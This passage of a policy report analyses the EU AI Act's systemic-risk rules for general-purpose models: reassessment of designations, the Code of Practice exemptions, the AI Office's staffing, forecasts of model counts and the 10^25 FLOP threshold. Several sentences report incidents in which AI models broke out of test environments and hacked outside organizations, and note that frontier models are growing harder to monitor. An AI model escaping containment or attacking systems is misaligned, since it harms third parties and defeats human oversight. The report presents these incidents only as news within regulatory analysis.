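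The provider has a good answer in the text. A rebuttal under Article 52(2) has to rely on the model's "specific characteristics", but Article 52(5) contains no such limit. It requires reasons that have "arisen since the designation decision", and a competitor's later release qualifies even if people expected such a release. The reassessment under Article 52(5) also concerns whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, and the European Commission expects the level that counts as most advanced to rise over time.

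Progress by competitors should therefore count if the request documents it. A provider could name the models that have overtaken its own, give results for all of them on the same tests, and show how much the gap has grown. The first request may come too early for this. In the example, the model is only 7 points behind after six months, and the gap between two successive leading models can be about that large. A gap of 17.5 points in June 2028 would be hard to dismiss.

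How useful this evidence is depends on why the Commission designated the model. The provider can use it to respond directly to a designation based on benchmark results. But if the Commission relied on the number of users, a competitor's better model does not weaken the case for designation until customers switch to it.

### The criteria that do not weaken with time

An old model's benchmark scores stay the same but become less significant as competitors improve. Training compute of 8 × 10^24 FLOP will likewise look less impressive as larger training runs become common, and so will the number of parameters and the size of the training data. The criterion on types of input and output also moves with the frontier, because it expressly refers to state-of-the-art thresholds.

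Autonomy and access to tools are harder to classify. A model that can run code and operate a browser keeps these abilities when other models get better at them. Its provider may also connect it to more tools, which would strengthen the case for keeping the designation.

The numbers of business users and end users do not depend directly on the frontier. Companies often keep an old model because it is cheap and they have already tested their products with it. Suppose the model in the example had 40,000 registered business users in the EU at designation and still has 25,000 in June 2028. By then it trails the record by 17.5 points, but the presumption of a high impact on the EU market still applies, and the Commission could reasonably keep the designation on that basis.

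The presumption may remain even if most of these customers leave. It applies when a model "has been made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users, which on a literal reading includes those who have since left. The criterion for end users also counts registrations, so it may include people who opened an account and never came back. If the Commission reads the criteria this way, both counts, like training compute, can only go up. Current use would be a better measure of current risk, and the Commission has ended designations under EU platform law when the number of users fell, as with Stripchat and Facebook Marketplace.

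*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It proposes that providers above certain thresholds report how much their models are used, both through the providers' own interfaces and through other companies' products. These figures would show when users have left. The study comes from the same series for the Joint Research Centre as the benchmark proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. But the Commission can specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block, and it could use that power to make the criteria count active users.

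Another, more basic reason to keep an old model designated is that some risks arise because many people use a model, whether or not it is at the frontier. Röttger and colleagues examine these risks, with bias as their main example. A slight bias in a model that helps screen job applicants affects few people if only a few employers use it, but could disadvantage a whole group if the model is used across the EU. Better models from competitors don't reduce this harm while people keep using the old one.

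The Commission has a better argument for keeping a widely used older model designated than the provider has for ending the designation. The provider could raise the serious objection that systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which its model no longer has. But Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII lists the number of users separately from benchmark results. Considering impact would have little point if only models at the frontier could qualify. The Commission would still have to explain what harm the model's reach could cause.

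The provider of such a model can influence the outcome by closing it to new customers, moving existing ones to a newer product, and then submitting the falling user numbers as new reasons. Those users would then be part of the case for designating the newer model.

### Designation for failure to notify

Article 52(5) covers only models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", which leaves out those designated under Article 52(1) because their providers failed to notify the Commission. The exclusion applies whether the provider hid the model or misjudged its training compute.

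Suppose a company estimates before training that its model will need 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't notify the Commission. Extra training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but nobody at the company updates the estimate. By the time the Commission finds out and designates the model, the company may have been in breach of the extra duties for many months.

The model was already classified because of its compute, and ending the designation would not change that. This explains the omission more simply than reading it as a penalty does. A right to reassessment would achieve little unless the provider could also overcome the presumption in Article 51(2). For the same reason, Article 52(5) can fully remove systemic-risk status only from models that have it through designation alone. In practice, these are models below the 10^25 FLOP line and models for which the Commission has accepted a rebuttal.

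The company's best option is probably to send the missing notification and attach its arguments against systemic-risk status. Article 52(2) doesn't expressly exclude arguments submitted with a late notification. The company can also raise them when the Commission hears it before deciding.

If the Commission agrees to consider the arguments, it may be more flexible than Article 52 suggests. According to the Commission's answers, it may consider information that a provider submits after notifying, and its decision on a rebuttal may "outline conditions for potential future reassessment". A provider could, for example, ask for a condition that the Commission will reassess the model once it trails the record by 15 points. This would give a classified model something close to the exit in Article 52(5), but only if the Commission chose to offer it.

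### Designations and the public list so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any designation under Article 52, and there was no public record of a reassessment. If it designated a model on 5 December 2026, the provider could not request a reassessment before 5 June 2027.

The Commission's supervision has so far concentrated on matters other than systemic-risk status. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. That investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape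 from a test environment.

Mätzler describes the AI Office's new complaint tool, whistleblower tool and reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These may help the Office discover more cases of failure to notify.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, together with Reddit and Roblox, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That decision applies to the ChatGPT service. It doesn't give systemic-risk status under the AI Act to any of the models it runs on, and losing the designation wouldn't change those models' status.

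The Commission had also not published the list of systemic-risk models by that date. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first version, which should cover both classified and designated models. The exception for trade secrets and other confidential information could justify leaving out a model still in training, since providers often have to notify the Commission before announcing it. The exception is a weaker reason to leave out a model already on sale, although listing it could reveal that its training compute was above 10^25 FLOP, which some companies prefer not to disclose.

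Without the list, customers and researchers have no official way to check which models have systemic-risk status. They also would not reliably learn that a model had lost it unless the provider or the Commission announced the decision.

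## Duties that lighten under the Code of Practice

A provider that can't end its model's systemic-risk status may still have less work to do to comply. Most leading Western developers have chosen to meet the extra duties in Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which removes some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one its provider already considers safe.

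### The code and its legal weight

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic-risk models. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each with numbered measures.

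The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the code's opening objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 55(2), only a harmonised European standard creates a presumption that a provider complies. Article 101 still requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

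According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code also informs the Commission's assessment of providers that haven't signed and comply by other means. Meta could therefore use the code's method for an old model, but would itself have to defend it.

The July 2025 text still seems to be current. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October study, refers to the measures by their original numbers.

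### Similarly safe or safer models

The lighter treatment depends on comparing a model with a "safe reference model". A provider can use a model as a reference if it meets three conditions:

- The model was on the market before 10 July 2025, or its provider has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models, and for any others if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
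- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Because of the 2025 cut-off, some models can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment. The drafters' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Each company can use its listed model as a reference if nothing suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable.

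Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause large-scale harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
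- No known difference between the models, for example in their design, tools or safeguards, is likely to make the risk materially greater.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the chapter always requires it to consider four of these risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A model that is worse than the reference model at cyberattacks but better at persuasion can therefore qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

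An old model will usually pass the benchmark test easily when its provider compares it with a newer flagship, but its safeguards are more likely to be a problem. The provider may have accepted the flagship's risks only because the flagship has good filters against dangerous requests. If the old model lacks those filters, it could be the more dangerous of the two despite its lower scores, and the provider would have to improve the old model's safeguards before claiming the exemption.

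### What the comparison removes

The provider of a systemic-risk model must normally use independent external evaluators in each full risk assessment (Appendix 3.5), unless it searches for qualified ones and finds none. While the model is on the market, the provider must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). Neither requirement applies to a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer.

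The provider of such a model also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report (Measure 10.2). If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly update of that report (Measure 7.6).

These exemptions all concern outside scrutiny and reporting. The provider still has to run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and monitor the model, and it must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office (Measure 7.3).

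Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, describes a larger effect in *The EU Code of Practice*, using the example of Anthropic training its large model Opus together with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them. The listed exemptions alone don't go that far, but the chapter also lets providers avoid duplicating assessments that are still appropriate, and cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on each other.

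Under a separate cybersecurity exemption in Commitment 6, a provider does not have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with downloadable weights. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. The exemption doesn't require a safe reference model, and a competitor's release can trigger it. The chapter does not cover the case where the old model is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous area, such as biology, so a cautious provider would keep protecting that model.

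### When the safety report needs an update

Before launch, the provider writes a "Model Report" for the AI Office that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include a serious incident, a new use of the model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. This rule applies to every systemic-risk model, regardless of age.

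A provider must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its own most capable models on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, behavior and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will launch a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

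A provider that skips an update avoids the paperwork and a new full risk assessment, although it could have reused the parts of the earlier assessment that were still appropriate. Once an update is final, the provider must give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

### An old model beside a new flagship

Suppose a company that has signed the chapter launches Model A on 1 October 2025 and its new flagship, Model B, on 15 April 2027. Both are above the 10^25 FLOP line. Model A is by then 18 months old, but the company keeps selling it because it is cheap and many customers have built products on it.

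Until then, Model A was the company's best model. The company regularly gave the model new tools and therefore had to update the report by 1 April and 1 October 2026. It could skip the update due on 1 April 2027 because Model B's release was two weeks away.

The company completes a full assessment of Model B, finds the risks acceptable and sends its report to the AI Office. Model A scores lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and the company gives it the same filters as Model B. If the models have no other relevant differences, Model A is now similarly safe or safer for every risk.

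| Task for Model A | Still required? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model and run light tests at suitable points | Yes | Measures 1.2 and 3.5 |
| Maintain effective safeguards | Yes | Commitment 5 |
| Justify the comparison with Model B to the AI Office | Yes | Measure 7.3 |
| Update the report if its reasoning no longer holds | Yes | Measure 7.6 |
| Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Yes | Commitment 9 |
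| Keep documentation until at least October 2035 | Yes | Measure 10.1 |
| Protect the weights against theft | Until a model with downloadable weights surpasses it | Commitment 6 |
| Update the report every six months | No | Measure 7.6 |
| Bring in external evaluators for a new full assessment | No | Appendix 3.5 |
| Give outside evaluators free access | No | Measure 3.5 |
| Publish a summary of the report | No | Measure 10.2 |

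The company might not have to make the six-monthly updates even without the comparison, because Model A is no longer its best model. But the chapter doesn't specify how many models count as a provider's "most capable", so a company with only two on sale can hardly be sure that the weaker one is excluded. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, could agree on a common interpretation. It discussed the implementation of safety measures in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

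The lighter duties also depend on Model B remaining a safe reference model. If an incident on 1 September 2027 gives the company good reason to think that Model B's risks are unacceptable, the company has until 1 March 2028 to find another reference for Model A. Otherwise, it must complete all the steps it had skipped for Model A, even though Model A hasn't changed.

A model that is 18 months old in December 2026 came out before August 2025, so its provider still benefits from the extended deadline for older models.

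### The best model of a trailing company

Suppose a smaller company launches Model C on the same day as Model B. Model C has the same scores as the older Model A, so it is equally far behind the frontier, but it gets much less relief.

The six-monthly updates apply because Model C is the best model its own provider sells. The company can skip them only if it leaves the model unchanged, is about to replace it, or finds a suitable reference model. Its own earlier models don't qualify because Model C scores higher. Model B would be strong enough, but the company can't inspect a competitor's closed model.

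A competitor's model with published weights could serve as the reference, but the weights alone may not provide enough information about its training and safeguards. The reference model must also have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have completed the code's assessment. Llama 3.1 405B meets the date requirement, but a new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would probably outperform it.

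It is reasonable to treat Models A and C differently when Model C launches, because the leading company has 18 months of experience with Model A and has just assessed a stronger model, whereas nobody has yet tested Model C independently. The difference becomes harder to justify once Model C has a similar safety record. Model C's provider then does more work than the leading company mainly because it has no stronger model on the market.

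The smaller company can drop the security measures as soon as a model with downloadable weights surpasses Model C. If it qualifies as a small or medium-sized business, it can also submit a less detailed report. More generally, the chapter requires scrutiny and documentation to be proportionate to the risk, which favors a shorter assessment for a model with modest capabilities.

In their statement, the drafters asked the Commission to go further and make clear in its enforcement priorities that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That limit would help the smaller company more than the code does, because Model C would be compared with the best models on the market, whoever made them.

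### New tools and new uses

An old model can become more capable without further training. Suppose the company lets Model A operate a web browser and run code, or gives it much more computing power for each answer. Measure 7.6 lists both kinds of change among its example grounds for updating the report. Because the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the improved version.

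The change may also end the lighter treatment. If Model B already has the same tools and still scores higher, Model A probably remains similarly safe. But if the company connects only Model A to laboratory equipment, the comparison no longer holds for biological risk.

The people who use a model can matter as much as its tools. GovAI criticizes biological risk evaluations for focusing on ordinary public access and paying less consistent attention to other settings, such as "trusted access" programs for selected users. A provider that gives such users an old model with fewer restrictions can't rely on a comparison based on the normal safeguards.

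### The drafters' reasons and their critics

External evaluation was controversial throughout the drafting. Several industry representatives objected that mandatory outside assessment would be too burdensome and go beyond the Act, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, while other participants wanted it. The second draft required external assessors before launch only in residual cases. The final chapter requires them by default but exempts similarly safe models, which looks like a compromise.

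The exemption also changed during drafting. In a sample safety framework based on the third draft, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, titled the relevant section "Safely derived models". In the version for the final code, METR (2025) titled it "Similarly safe or safer models". The final conditions do not require one model to be derived from the other, so the exemption can apply to an old model and an unrelated successor.

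The drafters justified lighter treatment on grounds of proportionality. They also wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models, which may explain why the exemptions work best for companies with several models near the frontier.

Simple tests can be enough to rule out a serious risk from a very weak model. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* gives the example of asking GPT-3 multiple-choice questions about biology. If it does too badly to be more useful than an internet search, the developer can rule out a serious biological risk with little effort. Such tests are less convincing for an 18-month-old flagship, which may do very well on them. If it scores lower than the new model, that shows only that it is probably less dangerous than a model whose risks the provider has judged acceptable.

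The provider also makes most of the judgments in that comparison, including which benchmarks and safety margin to use and which differences are material. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly define what compliance and "frontier" mean, and that choices such as when to stop testing should be visible in a public taxonomy. GovAI similarly finds that providers have considerable discretion over biological risk evaluations, and that their differing methods make the results hard to compare.

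The company must justify the comparison to the AI Office, which partly addresses this criticism. But the exemption removes both the outside evaluators and the public summary, so the Office may be the only body outside the company that can check whether the old model qualifies.

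## The AI Office and the number of models it supervises

About 40 people in the AI Office work on the safety of general-purpose models. They read safety reports, check comparisons between old and new models, examine rebuttals and follow up on incidents. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from one in March 2023 to at least 33 by mid-2025, and could reach 165 by the end of 2028. Whether the Office can cope depends largely on how much work a model still requires after it falls behind the frontier.

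### Models above the line so far

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, up from about 30 in April 2025. It also lists 22 models that are probably below the line but could be above it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra alone bring the total to 35.

Most of the 33 listed models are now far behind in training compute. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of them, and of those, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are within a factor of ten of GPT-6 Astra. One of the 33, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. The other 32 came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers still benefit from the extended deadline.

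The 33 models come from only 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up more than half the list. The other nine developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco, have one or two each.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast the count

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast for the Act's threshold. Kumar and Manning fitted it to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. They left out 2024 because the database was still incomplete for that year.

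Their method starts from the world's total AI compute and divides it up in three steps:

- They project total compute for training and running AI models, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the former.
- They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models.
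- They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years.

In that pattern, the share of a year's training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is about

(m / M)^k,

where M is the compute of the year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest receive 90% of the compute, and those in the next order of magnitude receive 9%. Kumar and Manning also had to assume how much of the year's compute the largest model takes. They used a range centered on about 16%, then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

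The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | Released that year within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
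| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number above a fixed line grows faster every year, while the number near the largest run stays at 14 to 16. A simplified version of the model shows why. If k is 1 and the largest model takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models above a threshold T is roughly

N ≈ ln(M / T) / s.

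When T is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, M / T grows about 4.1-fold a year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before (ln(4.1) / 0.16). The medians in the table imply nearly the same increase, with 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. When T is always a tenth of M, the formula gives about 14 new models every year (ln(10) / 0.16). Growth in total compute doesn't change this number, because the threshold rises with it.

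That second result is therefore stable only if the largest model's share of compute, s, stays about the same. If more companies could afford runs near the maximum, s would fall and the count would rise even with a moving threshold.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

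### Which models the forecast may miss or wrongly include

Kumar and Manning caution that their figures for models above the line may overstate the number in scope of the Act, because some models, for example in China, will never be on the EU market, and because companies may avoid releasing models that come under the rules. They were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models, and whether the Act would cover models launched before August 2025. The Act covers both groups, which makes an overcount less likely.

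The figures may be too low because the Act can also apply to companies that modify other developers' models. This is a smaller problem than it seemed in April 2025 because, under the later guidelines, only companies that retrain a model heavily count.

A bigger problem is that the database leaves out models that aren't notable. Most models near the frontier meet its criteria, but a growing share of those just above 10^25 FLOP will not. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) indicates the possible effect. It reports at least 324 models that probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, a level far behind the frontier, and only 156 of them were notable. The forecast is therefore most likely to miss models that are above the line but well behind the frontier.

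### The forecast compared with events

The forecast was accurate for mid-2025. Its median was 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, and Epoch AI's list has 33. No comparable count exists for late 2026, for which the median forecast is 77.

The forecast looks too high at higher levels of compute. According to public data, only four models are above 10^26 FLOP, while the forecast for the end of 2026 has a median of 24 and a lower bound of 12. Epoch AI made a similar forecast with a different method, based on investment, chip prices and the length of training runs. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 to 80. The low end of that range was based on disappointing AI progress and an end to investment growth, neither of which has happened.

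Secrecy must explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that some leading models, including most of the Claude models of 2026, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This doesn't reduce the AI Office's work, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is still above the Act's 10^25 line.

### The people who supervise the models

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has six units. Only some of its staff supervise models. Before its enforcement powers began, the office had more than 140 employees. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible.

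Later counts of the staff who evaluate models are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times reported about 40 people in the safety unit in September and found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

The AI Office is hiring more people, though not all of them will work on advanced models. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit was no larger in September, so these recruits had either not started yet or joined other units. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people, partly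 to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision.

Critics consider these numbers far too low. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff. The same article puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK's AI Security Institute started with, although the British institute enforces no comparable law. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to increase staff from 36 to 160 by 2030.

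The Office can get outside help with the technical work. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the 60 members of the scientific panel can warn it about particular models. According to the European Commission, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office has invited people with experience of risk evaluations to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which presumably means testing by outsiders who work inside a company. But the panel's members have other jobs, and officials still have to choose which models to test and decide what to do about the results.

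### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. Stan reported that in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its models had hacked three other organizations during testing.

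The Office's first formal step was its information requests of 24 August, which covered more than these incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers in the EU, found the Office "very cooperative" before August and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

The Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models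 are becoming harder to monitor.

That month, three civil society organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to have the Commission follow up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, and asked for the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

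That capacity matters for models near the line. Outsiders find it hard to tell which side a model is on, as with the 22 models that Epoch AI could not place with confidence. The Office can demand the provider's records, but somebody has to read them and check the calculation, even if the model turns out to be below the line and far from the frontier.

### Models per staff member

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter whether models keep their systemic-risk status. It uses Kumar and Manning's median forecasts and assumes that 36 people supervise the models that have it, each working 220 days a year, without outside help.

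In one scenario, every model above 10^25 FLOP keeps its systemic-risk status indefinitely. In the other, a model has the status only if its training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run when it is released, and it loses the status after two years. Two years is about how long the largest known training run has taken to grow tenfold since GPT-4. Both scenarios assume that every model is on the EU market and that no provider withdraws one.

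| Scenario | Date | Models | Models per staff member | Working days per model each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status persists | End of 2026 | 77 | 2.1 | 103 |
| Status persists | End of 2028 | 165 | 4.6 | 48 |
| Status ends after two years | End of 2026 | 29 | 0.8 | 273 |
| Status ends after two years | End of 2028 | 31 | 0.9 | 255 |

If status persists, each person has more than five times as many models to supervise at the end of 2028 as in the other scenario. The 90% interval runs from 103 to 306 models, which would mean 2.9 to 8.5 models per person.

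Hiring would narrow the gap but not close it. If the staff grew steadily from 36 in July 2026 to the 160 that the think tanks want by the end of 2030, there would be about 104 people at the end of 2028. With 165 models to supervise, that would be 1.6 models per person, still almost twice as many as with a staff of 36 if systemic-risk status ended after two years.

The figure for the end of 2026 overstates the current workload, because about 33 of the 77 models came out before August 2025. That leaves 44 models, or 1.2 per person. The extended deadline for the older models expires in August 2027, and the safety reports for those still on the market could all arrive within a few months.

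### How much work an old model causes

The calculation's weakest assumption is that every model needs equal attention. An overtaken model usually needs much less than a new one, although Kumar and Manning warn that the growing count "could strain governmental capacity". Under the code of practice, the provider of an overtaken model may no longer have to send six-monthly updates, and one report can cover several related models. Once the Office has examined an overtaken model, it may have nothing more to do unless there is an incident or the provider changes the model.

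The Office also deals with companies rather than individual models. It sends requests for information to the provider, and it can examine a company's testing methods and security once for all its models. The Office has three staff members for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. If OpenAI keeps selling an older model beside its new flagship, the Office has to consider another product but doesn't have to learn about a new company.

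This reply has limits, because several duties apply to each model separately. A provider has to give notice of each one, and the Office has to check any claim that an old model is as safe as a newer one. An incident with an old model can take as long to investigate as one with a new model. Documentation also does little to reduce the Office's work on models launched before August 2025, since many of their providers have yet to submit it.

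There is little sign so far that old models distract the Office. Its known investigation concerns recent incidents at two leading companies, and it can choose where to use its powers. AI Founders expects supervision by such a small team to be selective and to depend mainly on complaints. An old model that nobody complains about would then take up little time, whatever its legal status. A problem in such a model could go unnoticed even though its formal status suggests that it is being supervised.

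New models just above the line are likely to make more work for the Office than older models that have been overtaken. Many will come from companies that have never had a systemic-risk model, so the Office will have to assess their methods and security from scratch. Each company may also file a rebuttal, which the Commission must then decide. If half of the 40 new models forecast for 2027 came with a rebuttal, the Commission would decide 20 cases in a year, most of them about models far from the frontier.

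## Proposals to move the 10^25 line

The Commission could avoid most of these rebuttals by raising the compute threshold, because a company whose model is below the line has no presumption to contest. Article 51(3) lets it change the figure without a new law, but it has not done so. A higher line would free many overtaken models from the extra duties, but it could exclude some of the strongest models of 2026.

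### The power in Article 51(3)

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and Article 51 sets no date for a review.

That makes the duty hard to enforce. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones, but the law in that case set a deadline, which the Commission had missed. A government that wanted a higher AI threshold could bring a similar action, but it would have to persuade the Court that a change had become so clearly necessary that the Commission no longer had a choice.

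Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it could add a test score alongside the compute threshold. It could not use a delegated act to rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), because such an act can change only the parts of a law that the law itself allows to be changed this way.

Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission first consults experts from every member state, then adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the act. If both tell the Commission early that they have no objection, the act can enter into force sooner.

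The Commission's power over the compute threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, and either can revoke it at any time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced much of Article 97 in July but kept this power.

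Providers of models launched before August 2025 have to comply by 2 August 2027. If the Commission notified a delegated act on 1 February 2027, the objection period would end on 1 May or, with an extension, on 1 August, one day before the deadline. An act notified in the summer would come too late to spare these providers the work of complying.

### No draft act so far

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher line to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably broader than the one in Article 52(2). The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification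 of EU digital law.

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51, and the European Commission's consolidated text still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". Raposo mainly criticizes the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the description also fits the compute threshold.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update. The member states would discuss an update in the AI Board, but Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions only a review of technological developments,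 not the threshold. By early December, there was no public sign of a draft act or a consultation on one.

### Picking out the top 10 to 20 models

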